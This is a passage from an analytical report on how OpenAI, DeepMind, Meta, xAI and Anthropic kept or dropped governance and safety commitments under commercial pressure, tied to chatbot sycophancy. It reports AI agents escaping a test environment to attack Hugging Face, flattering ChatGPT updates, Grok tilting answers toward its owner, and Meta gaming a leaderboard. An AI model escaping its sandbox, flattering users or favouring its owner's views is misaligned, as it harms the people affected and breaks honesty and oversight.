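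### From donations to investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) set out to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It reasoned, much as LawZero does, that researchers without financial obligations could focus better on doing good. Donors committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

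In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short list of principles. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among its staff and backers. It also promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI also wrote that safety advocacy alone would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge, which gave it a reason to grow.

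None of the Charter's principles concerns how a model should treat its users, which is natural because OpenAI had no consumer product in 2018. As a result, OpenAI could later train ChatGPT on users' ratings, or release the version that brought the most users back, without clearly breaking any promise in the Charter.

By March 2019 OpenAI had decided that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computers and staff, because the most impressive AI systems also used the most computing power (OpenAI, 2019). To raise the money, it created a company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn a limited return, up to 100 times the investment for the first round, and the nonprofit would own everything above the limit.

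The safeguards were strong on paper. Everyone who invested or took a job signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

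OpenAI also wrote that it was focusing on new technologies, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. It was describing its plans at the time, without promising to keep to them. It started selling access to its models in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it did not have to amend the Charter to change from a research laboratory into a consumer business.

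### The board removes Altman and takes Altman back

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board did not need the investors' approval. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and several outside critics, cites a Reuters report that some investors considered suing the board. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal left the board.

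The board kept its legal power, but it could not run the company if nearly all the staff left. Employees had equity to lose, a motive *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* would predict. The board also gave little explanation, which probably turned many of them against it, so money may not have been the main reason.

The board's public explanation didn't mention a product decision, so the crisis isn't direct evidence about flattery. It does suggest that the power to replace a company's leaders is a poor tool for correcting a product, because a board that disliked one version of ChatGPT would be unlikely to risk the whole company to stop it.

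In May 2024 OpenAI closed its superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in October 2026, lists three more safety teams that OpenAI has since dissolved: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Closing a team doesn't prove its work stopped, because a company can move the staff elsewhere. But the promise of computing power specified an amount, unlike most of the Charter's promises, and OpenAI could still drop it without anyone's permission.

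### A plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would have kept shares in the corporation but had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

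The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the right to object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had begun a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California was also investigating. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged both to step in, arguing that the directors could not lawfully give away nonprofit control because it was part of OpenAI's charitable purpose.

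On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. But in a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it complied with all its obligations and that many of its critics' claims "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

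This reversal is the best evidence in OpenAI's history that the nonprofit form can restrain a company. Two officials with legal authority made one of the world's most valuable start-ups change its plan. As with the Hershey trust, though, they acted on a large public transaction.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $130 billion. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts Microsoft's share at 27%, which leaves 47% for other investors and employees. In return for not objecting, the two attorneys general obtained a set of commitments. The main ones, as set out by the Delaware office and in an agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, are:

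- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the Foundation and must publish the Charter.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
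- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second Foundation director had to stay off it too.
- The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

These terms are harder to change than anything OpenAI had promised before. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission. But the Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, and the agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

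This left the nonprofit much better off than the December 2024 plan would have, but worse off than it was under the 2019 structure. According to Not For Private Gain, the mission used to come before profit in every decision, but now does so only on safety and security. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI once somebody built it, and the limits on investors' returns disappeared.

The new shares also changed what the nonprofit stands to gain. Its earlier stake was reportedly about 2%, plus everything above investors' limits. If a more flattering ChatGPT added $1 billion to the company's value, the nonprofit's 26% stake would gain $260 million, compared with $20 million under the earlier terms if investors were still below their limits. The nonprofit will receive further shares if the price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Not For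 Private Gain warns that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee toward speed. The same incentive would apply to any popular release, including a flattering one.

### Could anyone have stopped a flattering model?

Neither the Delaware announcement nor the California agreement mentions sycophancy. The closest provision in the California agreement is a promise to keep taking measures "to mitigate risks to teens and others". Otherwise, whether the committee can act on sycophancy depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The committee's powers come from a September 2024 board resolution that was still unpublished when Not For Private Gain asked for its release in November 2025, so outsiders can only guess at the limits of those powers.

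A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions could reasonably count as a safety problem, especially after the reports of severe harm in 2025, but a forecast of 0.25 where the evidence supports 0.20 almost certainly would not. Because such an error falls outside safety and security, the directors may weigh the founder's interest in an accurate forecast against the revenue from a pleasant one, as the directors of any public benefit corporation may.

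The GPT-4o update of April 2025 gives some idea of how much the committee's power mattered in practice. OpenAI released it while the 2019 structure, which put the mission first in everything, was still in force. A resolution from the previous September made the committee responsible for overseeing safety in model releases. Yet OpenAI's account of the decision describes automated tests, expert testers and a trial with users, and mentions no role for the committee. The strongest legal protection OpenAI ever had did not influence the people choosing between versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because nobody told the committee's members, or because they didn't regard excessive praise as a safety matter.

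The restructuring didn't close this gap. ChatGPT's staff received their new target for daily users in October 2025, the same month the attorneys general approved the restructuring. The California agreement doesn't cover such targets. OpenAI has promised to let problems with model behavior block a launch, but management can change that policy. If the Foundation formally added sycophancy to the committee's responsibilities, directors would have to ignore revenue when deciding about it.

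### Changes to the mission statement

American nonprofits describe their mission in yearly tax filings, and OpenAI's descriptions became shorter. Fortune (2026) found that the filings for 2016 and 2017 repeated the founding promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the filing for 2024 dropped both this phrase and any mention of safety. OpenAI's whole stated mission is now to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

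The deletion matters less in law than it may seem, because a nonprofit's certificate of incorporation fixes its purpose, and the new sentence closely follows the certificate. But Ebrahim, an expert Fortune consulted, thinks it will be hard to hold the boards responsible for safety when neither organization's mission explicitly mentions it. The 2025 conditions do discuss safety at length, but nothing similar replaces the language about freedom from the need for financial return.

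OpenAI also published new principles in 2026. According to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*, they omit the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and its sentence about a duty to humanity. Index.vn describes the new commitments as vaguer, with more suggestions for the industry and fewer promises from OpenAI. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-2026, as the California agreement requires. But the promise to stop competing is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concludes that the promise does not legally bind the company.

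### Who has tried to enforce the promises?

Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the charity for private profit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had come without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and, on 18 May 2026, unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

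The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI broke its founding promise, because the jury ruled only on a three-year time limit (Fortune, 2026). Since the suit was filed in 2024, the verdict implies that the three years began no later than 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Organizations tend to drift in small steps, so a donor who waits until the damage is obvious may sue too late, because the time limit may run from a much earlier step.

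State oversight is more durable. After the restructuring, California's attorney general could demand regular meetings and information. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state has since sued both OpenAI and its nonprofit parent, the Foundation. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the case concerns cyberattacks, not flattery. It relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary companies, so the state could have sued even if OpenAI had no nonprofit parent.

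The Foundation should be the first to notice a problem, but *OpenAI Report Card* counts nine of its 11 directors on the company's board as well. To overrule the company, those nine would have to overrule their own decisions. In September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as the second director who sits only on its own board. *OpenAI Report Card* also reports that Altman holds more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI, although the Charter promises to minimize conflicts of interest.

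### Advertising and the independence of answers

OpenAI's most explicit rule separating income from answers concerns advertising. In January 2026 it published five advertising principles, including "answer independence", which means that advertisements do not influence what ChatGPT tells users, according to PPC Land. OpenAI began testing advertisements on 9 February with some American users of the free and cheapest paid versions. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for recipe ideas and sees an advertisement for grocery delivery below the answer.

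If OpenAI follows the rule, advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI will still earn more when people use ChatGPT more. Suppose ChatGPT shows one advertisement for every five replies. A founder who is told that the business has a 20% chance of making a profit might leave after five replies and see one advertisement. If told 35%, the same founder might ask for a budget, a pitch and a hiring plan, and see four advertisements in 20 replies. The higher estimate would earn OpenAI four times as much, even though no advertiser influenced it. If OpenAI then chooses the version of ChatGPT that people use most, income from advertising will favor flattery even though the rule holds.

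In a March update, OpenAI reported that advertisements had no effect on consumer trust metrics and that few people dismissed the ads, and it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These figures can't show whether ChatGPT's answers have changed. A more flattering ChatGPT might well score better on trust, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering adviser more. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't audit whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted responses to favor a product, because they can't see its training data or fine-tuning.

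Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the week the tests began. In a *New York Times* essay, she wrote that she expected the first advertisements to follow the principles, but feared that the income from them would later give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules. So far, no evidence shows that an advertiser has changed an answer. OpenAI also has a legal reason to keep advertisers from influencing answers, because it promised consumers that they wouldn't. If it secretly sold that influence, California could sue under the same unfair-competition law that it is using over the Hugging Face attack.

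### A stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported that it could go public as early as that fall. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as "happy to be able to do that as a private company", where "that" is the work needed on safety and alignment.

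The company's directors already have to ignore shareholders' interests when they decide about safety, so in theory a stock market listing should not affect those decisions. Altman's remark suggests that in practice it would. Decisions about how agreeable ChatGPT should be have less protection, and a listed company would have to explain disappointing user numbers to the market every quarter.

### Which commitments lasted?

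| Commitment | What became of it |
|---|---|
| No need for financial return (2015) | Abandoned in practice from 2019, and gone from the 2024 tax filing |
| Limited returns for investors (2019) | Abolished in 2025 |
| Mission before profit in every decision (2019) | Narrowed in 2025 to safety and security |
| Nonprofit appoints the directors | Kept in form, but nine of 11 Foundation directors sit on both boards |
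| Charter, with its promise to stop competing | Kept in form, but missing from the company's certificate and the 2026 principles |
| Duty to humanity (2018) | Never became a rule for ratings, releases or staff targets |
| Committee's power to halt a release | No public sign that anyone used it against flattery |
| Advertisements don't influence answers (2026) | In force, but outsiders can't check it |

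OpenAI's promises were mostly about AGI and humanity, so they gave its staff little guidance on an ordinary product update. Until 2025, the nonprofit's board could both enforce the main promises and revise them. Outsiders had an effect only where a public official could block a transaction, which is why control of the board survived and the limits on returns did not.

OpenAI faced pressure from the cost of computing, the staff revolt of 2023, and competitors that made every loss of users look dangerous. It compromised on money each time.

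ChatGPT clearly became more flattering in April 2025, but that change is hard to connect to OpenAI's legal structure. Complaints from users and the company's own staff led to the correction. GPT-5, which flattered less, came out in August 2025, before the restructuring. Nobody has shown that any change of legal form made ChatGPT's answers more or less truthful.

### OpenAI's defense and the critics' reply

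OpenAI argues that a nonprofit living on donations could not have stayed at the frontier, and the figures support this. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025), 250 times what its founding donors had pledged. If it had refused investors in 2019, it might have kept its principles and become irrelevant, and the Charter itself stated that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge. The company can also point out that the nonprofit still appoints the directors and owns one of the largest charitable endowments in the world, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*).

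Critics reply that the nonprofit controls the company only on paper. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. He overlooks the board's attempt to do so in November 2023, though the outcome rather supports his case. Critics also doubt that the endowment has benefited the public much so far. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly 0.02% of its holdings, and when it announced a $25 billion program that October, it didn't say when it would spend the money.

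OpenAI's need for capital is a good argument for taking investors in 2019, but a weaker one for abolishing the limits on their returns. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 with the limits still in place, although some may have paid that price because they expected the limits to go. The need for capital also doesn't explain the flattery. OpenAI could have taken every dollar of investment and still tested for sycophancy before each release, at almost no cost compared with its computing bill.

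The critics mostly overlooked this too. Not For Private Gain wanted the attorneys general to require records showing that the committee considered only the mission when deciding whether to release models, but its statement doesn't mention flattery or training on user ratings. Both sides argued mainly about who would control AGI and who would own the profits, while a product team decided how ChatGPT would talk to its users.

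### A nonprofit that sells no product

Most of what went wrong at OpenAI after 2022 can't yet happen at LawZero, so OpenAI's early years are more relevant. OpenAI was a nonprofit without investors for three years and three months, from December 2015 to March 2019. It gave up that status because it needed more computing power than donors would pay for. LawZero will reach the same age in September 2028, and it has a similar reason to grow because its guardrail has to keep up with the strongest AI agents.

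LawZero has more government funding than OpenAI had in its first years, and it should need fewer resources because it doesn't plan to build the most powerful agents itself. Its specification also bans training on the consequences of answers, which is a far more precise commitment than anything in OpenAI's Charter. But LawZero's researchers can rewrite the specification, just as OpenAI could drop its promise of computing power to the superalignment team.

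OpenAI's history can't show whether a predictor without users stays honest, because OpenAI had no such system to test before it had customers. OpenAI is also only one organization, with an unusually ambitious goal and an unusually successful product. Most nonprofits never receive an offer of billions of dollars. LawZero could receive such an offer if its predictor works well, and its donors and governments would then have to decide whether to match it.

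## How did commitments fare at DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic?

Besides OpenAI, four other developers made commitments that commercial pressure could test. Google gradually turned DeepMind, which had bargained for its independence, into the unit that runs Google's chatbot. Meta moved its open research lab from one product group to another and then cut its staff. xAI gave up its public-benefit status after about 14 months, while still describing its model as truth-seeking. Anthropic has kept its legal form and the trust that elects directors, but in 2026 it weakened its best-known safety promise. Some answers from xAI's model, Grok, also favored the company's owner, a problem that has little to do with pleasing users.

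### DeepMind's invisible board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders wanted Google's money and computers without losing control of their work. Hodson's 2019 magazine investigation, *DeepMind and Google*, reports that the two sides signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that came to exist. One source told Hodson that the contract had solid legal force, and another said that all three founders sat on the board.

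Either party could go to court over such a contract, but outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything. *Deep Mind* (2018), a blog's copy of an article from *The Guardian*, reports that the public first learned of the board through a leak. DeepMind refused to name the board's members or confirm that it had ever met. The agreement also concerned AGI, which nobody had built, so it probably gave the board no say over ordinary products.

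DeepMind's health division had a more practical barrier. From 2016 it developed Streams, an app that used records from British hospitals to warn doctors when a patient's condition got worse. Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from health care and technology to oversee the work, and DeepMind promised never to link the records to Google's products. In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and within days DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join it. DeepMind then wound up the panel. Moving the team had left the panel with nothing to supervise, so Google didn't need to overrule it. DeepMind maintained that the hospitals still controlled their data, which may well have been true.

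DeepMind's founders kept asking for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021. It had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. In 2017, according to Hodson, DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and lost £282 million. A laboratory with losses that large has little to bargain with except the risk that its scientists will leave. Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, so most of the reviewers would work for the company they might have to restrain.

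### From research lab to chatbot maker

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google wanted products from its researchers. On 20 April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Brain, its other leading AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes this as the company's latest move to keep from falling behind. In the memo *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the unit's research would "help power the next generation of our products and services". In a separate memo, *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Hassabis added a vice president of product to the leadership team and announced a scientific board drawn from Google's own research groups. Neither memo mentions the Ethics Board.

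On 17 October 2024 Google also moved the team behind the Gemini app, its consumer chatbot, into DeepMind. Pichai (2024) wrote in *The AI opportunity* that the move would "improve feedback loops", get new models into the app quickly and make post-training more efficient. Post-training is the stage in which developers adjust a finished language model, often using people's ratings. The reorganization shortened the path from user feedback to training, which a firewall around a predictor would block. This helps a chatbot, because engineers who hear about wrong answers sooner can correct them sooner. But if the same unit built a predictor for founders, only its own restraint would keep the app's ratings out of the predictor's training.

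In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs DeepMind and the development of Gemini, and reports to Google's chief executive, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Dean said working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply Discovery Loop's computing power, so the new company may find it as hard as DeepMind did to disagree with its backer.

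DeepMind's 2014 promises came up again over military work. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from July 2026, argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like Google's new deal with the US Department of War would happen. By its account, the deal lets the department use Google's models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, who resigned from DeepMind over the matter, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* of spending months asking respected people to help hold the lab to its commitment against such weapons. Nearly all declined. The text of the 2014 agreement isn't public, so it is unclear whether Google broke a contract or only an informal understanding.

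DeepMind did stay in London, and for years Google interfered little with its research. It also built AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and is one of the most successful predictors in science. AlphaFold made its name in a contest that compares predictions with shapes measured in laboratories. Commercial ownership did no obvious damage here, probably because biologists want the right shape and other scientists can measure it. Those conditions don't hold for our founder, who would like a high number that nobody can check for three years.

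### Meta's open laboratory

Facebook, now Meta, founded the research lab FAIR in December 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to lead it. The lab promised openness, which meant publishing its results and giving away much of its code. It never promised that Meta's products would give users true information, and outsiders had no right to enforce even the promise of openness. FAIR depended on the goodwill of Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and controls most of its shareholder votes.

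Meta's AI research lab, FAIR, moved closer to products in several steps. In 2022 Meta placed it inside Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets. A year later Zuckerberg created a separate product group for generative AI, which took over Llama, the family of language models FAIR had started. In 2024 Meta said it would bring the two groups closer together, and in mid-2025 both became part of Meta Superintelligence Labs under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang.

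In October 2025 Wang announced about 600 job cuts in that division. SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025) reports that the cuts affected three of its four teams: research, product and infrastructure. Most of them fell on FAIR, according to a *New York Times* report cited in SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reports that the cuts did not affect the fourth team, TBD Lab, which builds Meta's newest large models and includes many highly paid recent hires. LeCun left soon afterwards to start a company.

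Meta had promised to invest $72 billion in AI that year, according to Fortune (2025), so it wasn't short of money. Wang's explanation was that in a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". That is a sensible aim for a company that thinks it is too slow, but it is the opposite of a firewall, which works by requiring a conversation with someone who may say no.

Still, FAIR was partly a success. Meta paid for open research for more than a decade without any legal duty to, and competitors built on the results. OpenAI's contractual limit on investors' returns lasted six years. An owner's goodwill can last longer than a formal rule as long as the owner has little reason to withdraw it, but Meta cut the lab once Zuckerberg decided it was falling behind competitors.

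The best evidence about Meta's answers comes from the product group. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the high rank that an experimental version, tuned for conversation, had earned on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers. The downloadable version ranked far lower when the site tested it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the release.

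This was release selection on a larger scale than in the earlier example of ten predictors. If approval follows a bell curve, the best-liked of 27 versions is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. Visitors vote partly for correct answers, and the ranking doesn't show whether the conversational version was less truthful. But it does show how far the model that wins votes can differ from the one a company releases. FAIR's tradition of open research didn't prevent this, because another group made the decision.

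### xAI's promise to seek the truth

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and has described Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". Of the companies discussed here, xAI has made the promise that sounds most like the purpose of a predictor.

xAI chose a legal form that matched its stated aim of "truth-seeking". It became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business register, dates the company's formation to 9 March 2023. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that the law required an outsider to assess the company's public impact every year and the company to publish a report. Delaware law requires less. An outsider who took "truth-seeking" seriously could have used the assessment to check how often Grok was right.

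xAI ended this status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over its own commitment to the public at the time. The change attracted so little notice that a year later Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies with a public-benefit form.

xAI then merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owned, in March 2025. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined company in February 2026. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought it with plans to focus on data centers in orbit, and that on 1 April SpaceX filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

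SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its filing for investors, places Grok and X in the same business segment and gives a combined count of their monthly active users. A supposedly truth-seeking model therefore shares an engagement metric with a social network. In the filing, SpaceX also repeats its promise of truth seeking, which it defines as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence and logic. This definition describes quite well what a predictor should do, but it includes no test that Grok could fail. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX also warns investors in the filing about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes.

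Hardly anyone can hold Musk to the definition. He controls about 85% of SpaceX's votes, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. CII (2026), a letter of objection from a council of large investors, points out that holders of a special class of shares elect 51% of the directors as long as one such share exists. Musk holds most of those shares. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trustees also elect directors through a special class of shares. Holders can use such shares to protect a mission or their own control.

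### When answers lean toward the owner

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said a recent hire had made the change without approval, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in unrelated conversations. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change, and it started publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could inspect them, an improvement that few of its competitors matched.

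In the next episode, Grok apparently consulted Musk's views without being told to. After xAI released Grok 4 in July, several users asked for its opinion on disputed questions and saw it search X for Musk's posts before answering. Willison, the programmer who had criticized OpenAI's release of its flattering update, reproduced this with a question about Israel and the Palestinians. He found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to search for Musk's posts. His best guess was that Grok treated Musk's view as relevant to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the prompt, acknowledging in the new wording that copying the opinions of its creators was the wrong policy for a truth-seeking AI.

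In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and ranked among the greatest minds in history. Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting", and many of the replies disappeared. Manipulation may be part of the explanation, since users were competing to get the silliest answer. Screenshots like these don't show how often a model gives such answers.

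A *New York Times* analysis from September 2025 is better evidence, because it compared successive versions of Grok on the same 41 political questions. Between May and July, the answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on some others. When Grok answered that the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation, Musk publicly apologized for the answer and promised to fix it. The next day Grok named low birth rates, one of Musk's favorite concerns.

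Musk says earlier versions had absorbed a left-wing bias from the internet and the changes corrected it. The analysis can't rule this out, because most of the questions had no checkable answer. It does show that an owner who disliked an answer could have it changed overnight. Similar changes to a predictor would be easier to judge, because events may later show the altered probability to be wrong.

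The earlier arithmetic for flattering a user also works for an owner. Suppose the founder plans to compete with the company that owns the predictor, and the owner has said publicly that such rivals have a 5% chance. If training penalizes distance from the owner's opinion with a weight of 0.5, the best report falls from 0.20 to

(0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) / 1.5 = 0.15

Bias toward an owner's opinions is harder to detect than flattery of users. When a predictor flatters users, an optimist and a pessimist with equally good plans get different numbers, so a tester can pose as both and compare. An owner's opinion lowers both estimates equally, so that comparison doesn't reveal it. A general calibration test would probably miss it too. If one question in 50 touches on the owner's interests, an error of five points on those questions moves the average by only a tenth of a point. The tester would have to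 work out which subjects the owner cares about and check those separately.

Barriers against engagement metrics don't stop a company from giving its owner's opinions extra weight, even if the training team never sees a thumbs-up rating and the company ignores all its A/B tests. Dividing control among several people makes it harder for one of them to favor their own opinions, but only if they disagree. For LawZero, the subjects to check for this bias would include the risk from AI agents and the merits of Scientist AI.

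### What Anthropic has kept

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, and it has remained one. SpaceX's May 2026 filing described it that way, in a passage quoted in *SpaceX S-1*, a forum thread started by the user cachecow.

Anthropic's more unusual feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, which elects directors. The trustees could choose one director at first and eventually a majority of the board. They used this right slowly, choosing the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, although they could reportedly have filled a majority of the seats from late 2024. In April 2026 they added Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug maker Novartis, which gave their appointees a majority.

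Anthropic kept its promise about board seats, though later than it could have. The trustees have never publicly opposed management, so how they would act in a conflict is unknown. They also have only indirect influence over the decisions that matter for a predictor. They choose directors, who oversee the managers who decide which version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to release. The trust is entitled to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, but releasing a slightly more agreeable Claude would almost certainly not count.

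Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of LawZero's directors, has also been an Anthropic trustee since January 2026. If LawZero ever offered Anthropic its guardrail, he would have duties on both sides. This overlap needn't do any harm, and trustees have no shares to protect.

### A promise about advertising

On 4 February 2026, shortly before OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no advertiser influence on Claude's answers. Anthropic's reasoning went further than OpenAI's rule of answer independence. The company argued that advertising income would create a motive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be short.

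In the earlier advertising example, a flattering forecast kept the founder talking for 15 extra replies. With a monthly subscription, those replies use computing power and bring in no revenue. The pledge therefore removes the reward for longer conversations with subscribers, but Anthropic still gains when satisfied subscribers renew. If 1,000 founders pay $20 a month, and 80% renew after honest forecasts but 85% after flattering ones, flattery is worth $1,000 a month.

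Much of Anthropic's income comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text Claude processes, so Anthropic still earns more from heavier use. However, a business that runs Claude on thousands of tasks can check the results against what it needed and will often notice errors. This probably gives Anthropic a stronger reason to make Claude accurate than a founder's single subscription does.

Nobody outside Anthropic can do much to enforce the pledge. The company left itself room to reconsider, saying that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to. But it also marketed the pledge, building a Super Bowl campaign around it that made fun of ads in chatbots. Customers who came for that reason might leave if Anthropic changed course, so breaking the pledge would hurt the company more than if it had never made one.

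A second document, the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, describes how the model should behave. It tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. No promise by OpenAI's nonprofit, DeepMind or FAIR addressed the subject as directly. But OpenAI also had a written principle against sycophancy when it released its flattering update, and Anthropic can edit the constitution whenever it likes.

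### The promise that Anthropic changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out which safeguards the company had to have in place before it trained or released more dangerous models, and committed it to pause if they weren't ready. A pause could have put Anthropic behind competitors, who were free to continue, and for a while the promise was the company's best evidence that it would put safety before growth.

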